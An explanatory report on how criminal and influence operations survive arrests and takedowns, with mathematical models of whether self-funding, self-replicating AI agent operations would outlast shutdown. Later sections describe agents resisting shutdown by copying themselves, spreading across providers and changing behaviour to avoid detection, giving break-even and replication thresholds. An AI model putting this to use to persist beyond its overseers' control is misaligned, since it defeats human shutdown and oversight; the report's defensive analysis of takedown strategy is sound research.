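# Survival of criminal and influence operations after arrests and takedowns, and whether self-funding AI agents would survive better

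## What arrests, raids, seizures and bans take from an operation

A takedown is any action by police, courts, companies or platforms to stop an operation, whether by arrest, raid, seizure, sanction or ban. Takedowns are the usual response to organised deception online. Fraud networks trick people out of their money, and the largest run scam compounds, which are guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, carry out the fraud. Influence operations are coordinated, deceptive efforts to sway public opinion, usually through fake accounts or sites. Some are run from staffed offices called troll farms. Many fraud networks and influence operations come back, move or split after a takedown.

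AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and to act through software, raise the same problem. An agent operation consists of one or more agents pursuing a continuing mission, with their own accounts and funds and no human directing the daily work. A self-funding operation also earns at least the full cost of its continued operation, so arresting its maker would not cut off its money, and closing one of its servers might not stop it. Whether it would survive better than a fraud gang or a troll farm is hard to judge, because researchers have tracked human operations in the field but know agent operations mainly from models, laboratory tests, a few incidents and argument. The comparison has to start with what an operation loses in a takedown and what it must then replace.

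### The parts of an operation

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, drew up a common checklist for hacking, fraud and influence operations, based on the cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle. They define an asset as anything the operation controls or can get into, including fake accounts, websites, malware, cryptocurrency wallets, SIM cards, bank accounts, office buildings and furniture, such as the beanbags at one Russian troll farm. The Internet Research Agency, the original Russian troll farm, began in 2013 by renting offices in Saint Petersburg and bought credit card and bank account numbers from online sellers. Even a tiny operation needs an internet address and, on most platforms, an email address or phone number.

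The US Justice Department's indictment *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025) gives an unusually full inventory of a fraud network. It charges Chen, the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Its claims are allegations, though prosecutors cite the group's own ledgers and messages for many of them. They allege that Chen and a few executives organised the business, and that trafficked migrants did the work in at least ten compounds. One ledger listed which building and floor ran which scheme. Chen kept documents on two "phone farms" where 1,250 handsets controlled 76,000 social media accounts. To reach victims, an associate helped procure millions of phone numbers and account passwords from an illicit marketplace, and a local network in Brooklyn assisted one compound's investment scheme. The group moved its money through professional launderers and its own gambling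 and cryptocurrency-mining businesses. Executives bribed officials for word of coming raids, and one of them ran a "risk control" function that monitored investigations and bargained with foreign police.

A network doesn't need to own everything it uses. In OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, Delphine Schantz of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) compares the scam groups' model to corporate franchising, with the same criminal networks offering laundering, trafficking and data harvesting. An operation that buys such services can buy them again after a raid. But their supplier is a tempting target, because many operations lose a service when it is shut down.

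A troll operation has much the same parts as a criminal one, but their relative importance differs. In 2024 the Justice Department described Doppelganger, a campaign to weaken support for Ukraine and influence elections. Three Russian companies allegedly ran it under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. Their assets included web domains that imitated real news outlets, invented media brands, fake profiles of American citizens, influencers and paid advertisements. The audience takes the place of the victims but does not have to pay, since a state-backed operation can survive at a loss for as long as the state finds it useful.

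### What each measure reaches

No single measure touches every part on these lists.

| Measure | What it removes | What it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | The people in custody, with their knowledge and contacts | Colleagues at large, funds, code, servers, any patron |
| Raid | One site, its equipment and the workers found there | Other sites, absent organisers, money held elsewhere |
| Infrastructure seizure | Servers and domains | People, backups, funds, the ability to register new domains |
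| Freezing or forfeiture of funds | Reserves within reach of a bank, an exchange or a court | The means of earning more |
| Sanction | Travel, and dealings with banks and suppliers that comply | Staff and equipment in countries that do not apply it |
| Account ban | Accounts on one platform and their followers | People, content, accounts on other platforms |

Authorities often combine these measures. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* announced a forfeiture action against about $15 billion in bitcoin that the United States already had in custody, and SecurityWeek reported that the United States and Britain sanctioned the company at the same time. That is an enormous loss of reserves, but it does not by itself free the people held in a compound in Cambodia. Against Doppelganger, the Justice Department seized 32 domains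 and the Treasury sanctioned ten people and two entities, but the Russian companies kept their staff and their patron.

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Many also steal data and name the victims who refuse to pay on a public "leak page", which lets outsiders see whether a gang is still working and compare the effects of different measures. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues matched 29 interventions with the leak pages of 134 groups between late 2019 and March 2024. In 12 cases, including four of the five sanctions, the group had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. In the other 17, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two changed their names.

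The individual cases fit the table fairly well. Police arrested six people connected with the gang Cl0p in June 2021, apparently from its money-laundering side, and Cl0p kept operating. Freezing some of its cryptocurrency did not stop it either. Three of the four cases that combined an arrest with a server takedown ended the group's publishing. Taking down a leak page was the measure most often associated with a group stopping, although most of the 13 experts whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed had thought it merely symbolic.

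Seven stops out of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meurs and colleagues tested the figure against a baseline of zero, which assumes that no gang would have stopped on its own. They cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted 70 days, so some of the seven would probably have stopped soon anyway, but nobody knows how many.

### What counts as survival

Survival here means that activity continues or resumes after a takedown with the same people, brand, code or organisation. Any one of these is enough, so the definition is generous and covers quite different events.

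The simplest way for an operation to survive a takedown is to return under the same name. In *Exposure, Enforcement, and Then What?*, Riddell, Graf and Foster followed "Enemies of the People", a campaign that published personal details of American election officials in December 2020. The FBI attributed it to Iran. After platforms suspended its sites and accounts, a new website appeared in January, presented as the return of the old one.

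Rebranding keeps the people and usually some of the code but gives up the name. Losing the name hurts a ransomware gang because victims pay only if they believe the gang will hand over the key. Displacement is the movement of an operation, its workers or its customers to another place, platform or provider. It can begin before any raid. In Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, a UNODC official describes the global expansion of Asian crime groups as partly a hedge against future disruption at home. An operation may also split into smaller units. Meurs and colleagues found only two ransomware groups, Conti and Maze, that split when they rebranded, though police worry a good deal about splitting.

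When a competitor takes over a broken-up gang's customers or targets, the gang has not survived, although victims may not notice the difference. A police force that counts gangs will report a success, even though fraud losses may not have fallen.

Which of these outcomes an operation is assigned depends on the definition used. Nimmo and Hutchins treat an operation as new if it has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. In early 2020, people associated with the Internet Research Agency set up in Ghana with new premises and infrastructure, posing as a local non-governmental organisation. They were a new operation under that definition, though the old one had survived if the test is whether the people are the same. The ransomware gang Hive went silent after a takedown in January 2023, and its operators later said they had sold their malware to another group, Hunters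 International. Meurs and colleagues counted Hive as stopped, although its code was still in use.

### Four yardsticks

Suppose an operation has plainly survived. The takedown may still have achieved something, and the verdict depends on what one measures.

Return time, the interval between the takedown and the resumption of activity, is the easiest measure to observe. Enemies of the People returned quickly, after about a month, but it then had a harder time reaching people. Riddell and colleagues found that the new site had no domain name of its own and relied on bare IP addresses and a proxy. Its promoters no longer used accounts that openly carried the brand and instead spread shortened links through fake personas.

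Victim counts from before and after an intervention are easy to misread when the two periods differ in length. For the gang Black Basta, Meurs and colleagues list 382 victims before a free decryption tool appeared and 42 after. The tool was known by 30 December 2023 and the data stop on 4 March 2024, so the second count covers about nine weeks, while the first covers the gang's whole earlier life. Cl0p went from 66 listed victims before the arrests to 464 after them, but there the later count covers the longer period. The paper's summary reports fewer victims among groups that continued, but its paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.143).

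An operation that survives a takedown may still have to rebuild what it lost. Meurs and colleagues cite research on sellers who moved to a new darknet market after police closed their old one. Most started again without their former identity, and so lost the reputation that had brought them buyers.

An operation exists to affect victims or audiences, and it can survive a takedown without doing so. When Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network, lost one persona on Twitter, it acquired existing accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account." But according to Nimmo and Hutchins, the network's posts typically drew no engagement from anyone outside it.

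### An operation without staff

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the most careful description of an agent built to outlast its maker. They ask for four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- *Resource autonomy*: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing power to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor.
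- *Persistence*: it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change.

A self-sovereign agent is therefore hard to shut down by definition. The factual question is whether any real agent operation would meet that definition. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet and that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

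They expect the properties to arrive in stages. An agent that depends on a sponsor stops when the sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials. An agent that pays its own bills can still be shut down while it has money, because somebody can close the host or account it runs on. To survive that, it must start new copies faster than others remove them. In the last stage, the agent can also revise its own methods. This leads to what they call "launch-and-detach", in which the launcher (the person or group that started the operation) could lose interest or disappear and the agents would continue.

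How exposed an agent is depends largely on where it gets its computing power. An agent on its developer's own computers is about as exposed as the developer, because a raid that seizes the machines also seizes the agent.

An agent that rents computing power through accounts depends on suppliers rather than on hardware in its developer's house. It usually rents a server to run its program and access to a language model for its reasoning. Many cloud companies require an identity check to open an account, and any of them can close the account later. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent that copies itself transfers its code, configuration, keys and memory. The model stays with its provider, so a thousand copies on different servers may all stop at once if one company cuts them off. This is a shared failure, one event that stops many copies because they depend on the same model, provider,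 wallet or account. Losing access to money can also cause a shared failure. Qu and colleagues think early agent families are likely to share a wallet with their developer, which suits the developer's interest in profit but, in the simplest version, also lets the developer cut off the funds.

An agent that runs a model on hardware it controls cannot be cut off by a model provider. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves the term self-replication for this fuller kind of copying, in which the agent deploys its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), application code and runtime environment on other machines. If those machines are rented, their owner can still shut the agent down. If the agent somehow controls the machines outright, they can still be seized or have their power cut. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how specialised hardware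 can seal an agent's cryptographic keys so that not even the person who deployed it can extract them, but this does not protect the agent's power supply.

The strongest statements of the persistence claim ignore these differences. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* says that none of the companies or token holders behind a sovereign agent can stop it, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) has a category of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents". Qu and colleagues make the weaker claim that no single actor can easily shut down such an agent, though several acting together might. A version that could be tested against evidence is that an agent operation that earns its own money and holds its own compute and accounts would outlast, or regrow after, takedowns that would end a human operation.

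A self-funding AI operation would have no workers to free, and once it ran independently of its organiser, arresting that person would not matter. It would still need accounts, servers, a way to move money and access to victims or an audience. Unlike a troll farm, it would also need an AI model. Human-run operations are also harder to stop than the claim that AI agents would survive better can suggest. Eight of the 17 interventions against active ransomware groups left the group operating under its own name, and according to the indictment, Prince Group paid for advance warning of raids.

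## Mathematical models of removal and regrowth

A takedown rarely removes everyone, so an operation's survival depends on which parts it loses and how fast it replaces them. Researchers have mostly used network models to study the loss of key members. Replacement is closer to a problem in population biology, and it matters most for agents that can copy themselves.

### Random losses and chosen targets

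A network model represents people or computers as nodes and the dealings between them as links. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links connected nodes at random, so most nodes had a similar number of links. In the other, called scale-free, new nodes tended to attach to nodes that already had many links, so most nodes had few links and a small number, called hubs, had a great many.

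They then deleted nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between any two that remained, a rough guide to how easily members can reach one another. Deleting 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the paths as short as before, because a random choice nearly always picks a node with few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled the average path length, and when about 18% had been deleted this way, the network broke into small fragments. The evenly linked network had no hubs, so targeting the deletions made little difference, and it broke up when about 28% of its nodes were gone.

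This suggests that police should arrest the hubs, which requires knowing who they are. Lambiotte (2025) describes data on covert networks as often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable. Da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, checked real arrests against the theory, using data from Brazilian raids on a dark-web child abuse ring between 2014 and 2016. The arrests damaged the network about as much as removing users at random would have. Even well-chosen arrests would have had to reach roughly 60% of the core users to break it up completely, compared with 18% in the scale-free model.

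Hubs may also be the wrong target for a small police force. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing the most important traders worked when the attack was large, but when it reached only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade.

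In the model of Albert and colleagues, the network does not replace a hub that is removed. Da Cunha and Gonçalves (2018), in *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, note that a criminal network can be treated as static only if police strike again before it recovers.

### Networks that repair themselves

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, also modelled recovery. They used Dutch police data on a cannabis-growing network to simulate the removal of people who were important for their contacts or skills. According to *The Paradox of Intervention* (Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), the missing member's contacts searched their social network for a substitute after each removal. One search rule favoured candidates with many links, another favoured those at a short social distance, and a third picked at random.

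After the network recovered from the police attack, the average path between its members was shorter, so it ended up more tightly connected. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) summarizes the research on Dutch drug trafficking networks as finding that every strategy was largely ineffective unless police acted while the network was young.

However, the shorter paths are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a grower reaches a buyer only through a broker. If police arrest the broker and the grower then finds the buyer directly, the path drops from two links to one. Van Elteren and colleagues remark that such rules can be expected to produce this result. A simulation in which the search for a substitute succeeds can show what a repaired network would look like, but not how often criminals repair real networks. Shorter paths also put the criminals at greater risk,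 since each member knows more people he could betray.

Diviák (2023), in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, based the recovery rules on data rather than assuming them. He estimated how the 54 members of a London street gang chose their partners in crime, simulated nine ways of removing members, and let the rest form new ties. Removing the most central and highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage, but the networks later became more compact. No new members joined in the simulation, because the data gave no way to estimate how many would. The smaller gang might not commit as much crime as before, even if its members were more closely connected.

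Van Elteren and colleagues went further and let the simulated people decide whether to remain criminals at all. Their data came from Dutch police intelligence, which they cut from 8,995 entries to 603 links among 295 people by dropping everyone whose role was unknown. In the model, a person gains from crime when the people around him fill the other roles that the business needs, and bears a cost that rises with his visibility. He changes his behaviour or his contacts with probability

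1 / (1 + e^(−gain/ε))

where ε measures how error-prone his decisions are. If the change would gain him nothing, he is as likely to make it as not, and if the gain is large compared with ε he almost certainly makes it.

In this model, an arrest cuts all of a person's links. Arresting brokers, the people who lie on many of the shortest paths between other people, reduced crime at first, but the effect wore off. Some interventions left more people active in crime but with fewer links between them, which would make them harder for police to see. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes the result as fragmentation into smaller, more organised groups.

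These are predictions, because the researchers fitted the model to the network's structure, not to what happened after real arrests. They point to Operation Venetic, in which European police made more than 800 arrests in 2020, but months later the Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam. The seizures show that drugs were still moving, but not whether the same networks had recovered or others had replaced them.

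The models also leave out much of what the table of takedown measures in section one covers. According to van Elteren and colleagues, Duijn and colleagues did not model the market in which the criminals trade. Van Elteren and colleagues' own model has no chain of command, because every relationship in it counts equally in both directions. A model made up only of people and their contacts also has no obvious way to represent a frozen bank account.

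### Four levels and two conditions

Copies of an agent need introductions less. A copy with its own funds and instructions can carry on without any connection to the others, so its money and the speed of copying matter more than its place in a network. Qu and colleagues expect four levels of development on the way to a self-sovereign agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
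| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold funds, earn its costs and buy services | A host or account provider shuts down the one running instance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new instances and pass on its keys, policies and memory | Takedowns outpace replication |
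| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own methods, test the changes and undo bad ones | No single administrator can, according to Qu and colleagues |

To reach the second level, an agent has to break even. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue must satisfy

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running the language model, cloud is the cost of rented computing and storage, and transactions are payment fees. Retries are the money the agent wastes on failed attempts, which could be a large cost for an unreliable agent.

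The condition for the third level concerns speed. The replication rate is how often a running copy produces another working copy, and the takedown rate is how often a running copy is removed. Persistence becomes practical, in Qu and colleagues' account, when

replication rate > takedown rate

They claim only that the family of copies then survives "partial shutdowns". They don't calculate how likely survival is, but standard population mathematics provides a way to do so.

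### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical, though laboratory tests give some evidence of what real agents can earn. Each copy of the agent earns $30 a day, costs $24 a day to run and needs $20 to start another. Its $6 daily surplus pays for 0.3 new copies a day. The takedown rate is 0.2 a day, so a copy lasts five days on average.

The simplest model of such a population is a birth-death process. Every copy has a constant chance per day of replicating and a constant chance of disappearing, whatever happens to the others. The next event in the life of a single copy is a takedown with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, and a replication with probability 0.6. Let *q* be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. After a replication there are two copies, and both families have to die out, so

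q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The smaller one applies when replication is faster than takedown, and equals the takedown rate divided by the replication rate. With *n* copies at the start, extinction requires all *n* families to die out, so its probability is (0.2/0.3)ⁿ, which is 67% for one copy, 13% for five and under 2% for ten.

An operation that starts with one copy can therefore meet the persistence condition and still be likely to fail. Like the Dutch network studies, the formula supports acting early, because the same takedown rate is much more likely to eliminate an operation with one copy than one with ten.

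If earnings fall to $25 a day, the surplus falls to $1. The replication rate falls to 0.05 a day, well below the takedown rate, so extinction is certain. Starting from five copies, there is a 96% chance that none is left after 30 days.

A copy earning $25 a day covers its $24 running cost, so it meets the break-even condition. To keep the number of copies steady, each copy must also earn its share of the cost of replacing lost ones, which is 0.2 × $20 = $4 a day. An operation whose copies each earn between $24 and $28 a day therefore covers its running costs but still shrinks, so the threshold for a self-funding operation in this example is $28.

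Defenders can raise that threshold without finding any more copies. If stricter identity checks doubled the cost of starting a copy to $40, the replication rate would fall to 0.15 a day and the operation would die out. Qu and colleagues describe a "taxation" arrangement in which each copy keeps its own wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. If the launcher took half of the $6 surplus this way, the replication rate would also fall to 0.15 a day and the operation would die out. An operation that pays its launcher therefore needs a larger surplus to survive takedowns than one that doesn't.

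The birth-death process overstates the agent's chances of survival because it allows a new copy to replicate immediately. The copy would first have to save $20, which takes three and a third days at $6 a day, and it has only a 51% chance of lasting that long. If each copy's savings disappear with it, the extinction probability rises from 67% to 95% when starting with one copy, and from 13% to 76% when starting with five. Copies can avoid this loss by pooling their money in a shared wallet, but if that wallet were lost, they would all lose their savings at once.

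Uneven income is another difficulty. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can survive on intermittent profits, but this requires reserves. Keeping one copy running for ten days without income would cost $240, enough to start twelve new ones. Building up such reserves slows replication, but an agent that spends everything on copies may lose them all in the first fortnight of poor income.

### When one event stops every copy

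The calculation for five copies assumes that their removals are independent. Five copies are much safer than one only because five separate families have to fail, so a shared failure, such as a ban by their common model provider, eliminates that advantage.

Suppose that, besides the individual takedowns, a shared failure happens on average once every 100 days. The probability that no such event happens in *t* days is e^(−t/100), and so

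probability of surviving *t* days ≤ e^(−t/100)

This limit does not depend on how fast the copies replicate. Even with a million copies, the operation has at most a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. As *t* grows, the limit shrinks towards zero, so the operation is certain to die out eventually.

The long run may be very long, though. If the shared failure came once every 20 years on average, the operation would have a 95% chance of escaping it in any one year. The argument shows that fast copying isn't enough for indefinite survival, but not that an agent operation would be short-lived. That depends on how often such failures happen, and nobody knows the rate for a real agent operation.

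An operation can lower the rate by spreading its copies across providers. Suppose it uses two providers, either of which could support the whole operation, and each cuts it off once every 100 days on average. After one does, the copies at the other need five days to establish a replacement. The operation ends only if the remaining provider also cuts it off within those five days, which has a probability of about 5%. The average time until total loss is therefore about three years, compared with 100 days for a single provider. This gain depends on the providers acting separately. If one tells the other what to look for, the second ban will probably arrive within the five days, and the operation will survive roughly as long as it would with a single provider.

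The copies' similarity could have the same effect as a common provider, because a company that learns to recognise one copy's behaviour can look for the same behaviour in all its other customers. An agent at the fourth level described by Qu and colleagues could respond by changing its methods, but they acknowledge that attempts at self-improvement can damage an agent's existing skills.

Repeated purges can wear down an operation even if each one misses some copies, provided they happen often enough. If copies replicate at a rate of 0.3 a day and are taken down at a rate of 0.2 a day, a large population grows about 7.4-fold in 20 days. A purge that then removes 90% of the copies leaves about three-quarters of the starting number, so purges every 20 days shrink the operation. With 30 days between purges, the population grows about 20-fold and so doubles each cycle despite the purges. The operation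 shrinks only if purges are less than about 23 days apart, which puts a number on da Cunha and Gonçalves's point about striking before a network recovers.

The copies may also compete with one another. If they all offer the same service, or try the same fraud on the same people, each new copy reduces what the others earn. Suppose every copy beyond the first lowers each copy's income by 10 cents a day. At 21 copies, each earns $28 a day, replication only just matches takedown, and growth stops. Without competition, 21 copies would have about a 0.02% chance of ever dying out, but with it they can't grow numerous enough to be safe, and a run of bad luck eventually wipes them out, after an average of between three and four years. An operation that kept finding new kinds of work could avoid this limit, so the ability to adapt may matter more for income than for avoiding bans.

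### Recruitment in place of copying

Much of this also applies to human networks, with recruits in place of copies and arrests in place of takedowns. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* models a hierarchy that grows as recruits join, while police follow its links and end each pursuit when they reach someone with a chosen number of connections. The best stopping point depends on the recruitment rate and the size of the population, so neither pursuing the leaders nor settling for street dealers is always best.

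*A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) also models finances. It uses a police investigation of a Camorra drug trafficking group in Naples to simulate five years of buying, packaging, retail sales, recruitment and arrests. Police in the model arrest several members at once, and may do so repeatedly. Groups that shared information freely and worked closely together did better when arrests were light, but groups that kept their members apart were more likely to survive when arrests were heavy. The model is based on one organisation, but agent copies would face a similar choice, because sharing a wallet or a memory makes them more productive but also easier to stop all at once.

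The comparison fails in some respects because a new copy of an agent has everything it needs to carry on the business, whereas a new courier doesn't know the suppliers and can't launder the proceeds. In van Elteren and colleagues' model, crime is profitable only when people in all the necessary roles work together. A human group may therefore collapse while most of its members are still free, if it loses the only people with a necessary skill. A birth-death model would miss this because it only counts members.

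Arrests are even less independent than the removal of copies. A raid on a scam compound can remove hundreds of workers in a morning, and a prisoner can give evidence against people the police had never heard of. A captured copy might also expose the wallet and accounts it shares with other copies, but only if it has access to them.

The largest difference is in what happens when nothing is left running. In a birth-death model, extinction is permanent because there is nothing left to copy. A human operation with no servers, accounts or active workers can start again if its organisers are free and remember how they did it. So can an agent operation whose launcher has kept the code and some money. Suppose that a shared failure stops such an operation after every 100 days of running and that the launcher needs ten days to restart it. Ignoring other losses, it would be active about 91% of the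 time. The same failure would permanently end an operation whose launcher had walked away or gone to prison. An agent that runs without its launcher is harder to stop by arrest, but the launcher is no longer there to restart it. The ten-day figure is invented, but researchers have measured how long human operations took to return after police closed criminal services.

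## Measured effects of closing criminal services

Some of the best measurements come from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. Researchers can count traces of these attacks week by week, which is rarely possible with other crimes. A booter subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters are much smaller businesses than scam compounds, but they also need servers, a way to take payment and customers who can find them.

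### Comparing a market with its own past

Police do not seize booters at random and leave the rest alone as a control group. Researchers therefore compare the market with its own past, using a method called interrupted time series analysis. They fit a model to the weekly number of attacks, allowing for the long-term trend and the time of year, and check whether attacks after a takedown fall below the level that the model predicts. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used a model of this form:

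log(expected attacks per week) = constant + trend + season + *c* × *D*

*D* is 1 in the weeks when the takedown is thought to have had an effect and 0 in all other weeks. For an FBI operation in December 2018, the estimate of *c*, the coefficient on *D*, was −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.675, attacks were about 32% below the expected level while the effect lasted.

The method is valid only if nothing else changed at the same time. Researchers must also decide which weeks count as affected. Collier and colleagues marked the periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted, then found that these periods matched known police actions and court cases. The close match is evidence of an effect. But a drop that researchers select because it is large will nearly always pass a significance test, and its measured length depends partly on their judgement.

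### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest evaluation. Some of the researchers had helped police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, and the police redirected visitors from the seized domains to a page that the researchers hosted, which logged 20.7 million requests.

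Vu and colleagues also needed to count attacks. In one common type, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoy servers that look useful for such attacks and record the requests. Vu and colleagues used two sets of decoys, together with alerts from customers of the security company Netscout. They also visited 207 booters every Monday to record the running attack totals that many display as advertising. They read 1,704 forum posts and 34,438 Telegram messages to see how customers and operators reacted.

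Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 (52%) returned, after a median of 19 hours. Most of these changed only the ending of their address. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The 19-hour median covers only the 25 sites that returned, out of 48. Half of all 48 were back only after the 24th return, which must have come much later than 19 hours, since a few slow sites raised the mean to 66 hours.

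All 11 booters seized in May returned, but nine of them had already survived the December wave, so the operators most willing to quit had gone. The complete return may therefore reflect which operators were left, rather than repeated seizures becoming less effective. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed. The remaining operators had also practised recovering, and the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site on it fell from eight hours after the first wave to two after the second.

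Most customers did not follow booters to their new sites. Visits to the sites that returned after the first wave of seizures settled 80–90% below what the seized sites had received, and the addresses that appeared after the second wave attracted almost no visitors. A booter could return within a day under the same brand, and presumably the same management, and still lose most of its business.

The number of attacks fell much less. The last column below converts the regression coefficients for the first wave into percentages.

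| Data | Weekly attacks before and after | Modelled fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers, first set (Hopscotch) | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
| Decoy servers, second set (AmpPot) | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| Netscout alerts, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (4–26%) |
| Netscout alerts, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

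UDP and TCP are two standard ways of sending data across the internet, and attacks that bounce off other people's servers use UDP. The paper puts the overall fall in attacks at 20–40%. The fall lasted about six weeks at most, and attacks recorded by the first set of decoys then rose above their earlier level. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the data.

Even six weeks may be an overestimate, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In data from the first set of decoys, the modelled dip was 37% at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, and 39% after the seizures a year later. In the Netscout data on UDP attacks, the dip was larger in 2021 (18%) than in 2022 (16%). Vu and colleagues still think that the seizures had an effect, because the other two sources showed a significant dip only in 2022, but they regard their estimate of that effect as an upper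 bound.

If the seized sites had lost most of their visitors, other booters (DDoS-for-hire services) must have been supplying the attacks by February. The two largest, which together accounted for over half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves of seizures but did not grow much faster than before. Most of the recovery in attacks came from small new booters. Nearly half the seized operations had ended, but victims were no better off after six weeks.

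### Arrests, sentences, seizures and advertisements

Vu and colleagues evaluated one campaign that combined several measures. Collier and colleagues had earlier tried to separate the effects of such measures, using data from decoys covering June 2016 to April 2019. They found five significant drops in attacks worldwide.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
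| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentences an author of the attack tool Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues conclude that broad measures work best, that closing one booter has a brief effect, and that court cases have no consistent effect. The Mirai sentencing seems to be an exception, since the largest fall followed it, but they point out that other events were disrupting the market at the time and that the effect varied greatly between countries. Other court sentences had no visible effect, including the two years' detention given in April 2017 to the young operator of the booter Titaniumstresser.

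Some of these events are hard to separate. If the Mirai effect began with the sentencing, its eight weeks ended just as the FBI seized the 15 domains, so the two drops may be one long drop modelled as two. In December 2016, during the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section, police in an international operation arrested 34 people and interviewed or cautioned 101. Those arrests may have caused some of the closure's apparent effect.

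Differences between countries are partial evidence that the Webstresser seizure caused the fall in attacks that followed. The fall was significant in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, which rarely extradites hackers. In the Netherlands attacks rose by 146%, probably in revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. A worldwide change in technology or a school holiday is unlikely to have produced that pattern.

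Search advertising, the cheapest measure, has some of the best evidence. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The advertisements appeared only in Britain, so the United States serves as a rough control. British attacks had climbed throughout 2017 but stopped growing while the advertisements ran, whereas American attacks grew faster than before. British growth resumed a couple of months after the campaign ended. The vDOS sentencing came just before the campaign and may explain the first few weeks of the pause, but not all six months. Vu and colleagues report that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

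*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the December 2018 seizures. It used traffic records from two internet providers and a large exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another. To learn what booter traffic looked like, the researchers had first bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters. In the 30 days after the seizures, traffic at the exchange point to one class of the servers that booters exploit fell to 22.5% of its previous level, but neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. One seized booter was back within three days on a domain that had been registered in June and kept unused, and the researchers could still log in with their old account.

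Collier and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the short period that Kopp and colleagues studied, from autumn to January, which was too short to adjust for seasonal changes. The teams also measured attacks differently. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received more than one gigabit per second from more than ten servers. This rule excluded 78% of the possible victims, so they could easily have missed a decline in small attacks on home connections. It is still plausible, as they argue, that attack traffic held steady because the police seized the websites selling attacks while the exploitable servers stayed online for anyone else to use.

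### Activity that the counts miss

Each of these datasets records only certain kinds of attack, so a change of method can look like a decline. After the FBI's 2018 operation, the decoys recorded roughly flat attack numbers, while the booters' own totals rose again from March 2019. Collier and colleagues think that booters were switching to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that can send traffic straight to a victim without bouncing it off a decoy. The decoy data alone would have made the operation's effect seem to last longer than it did.

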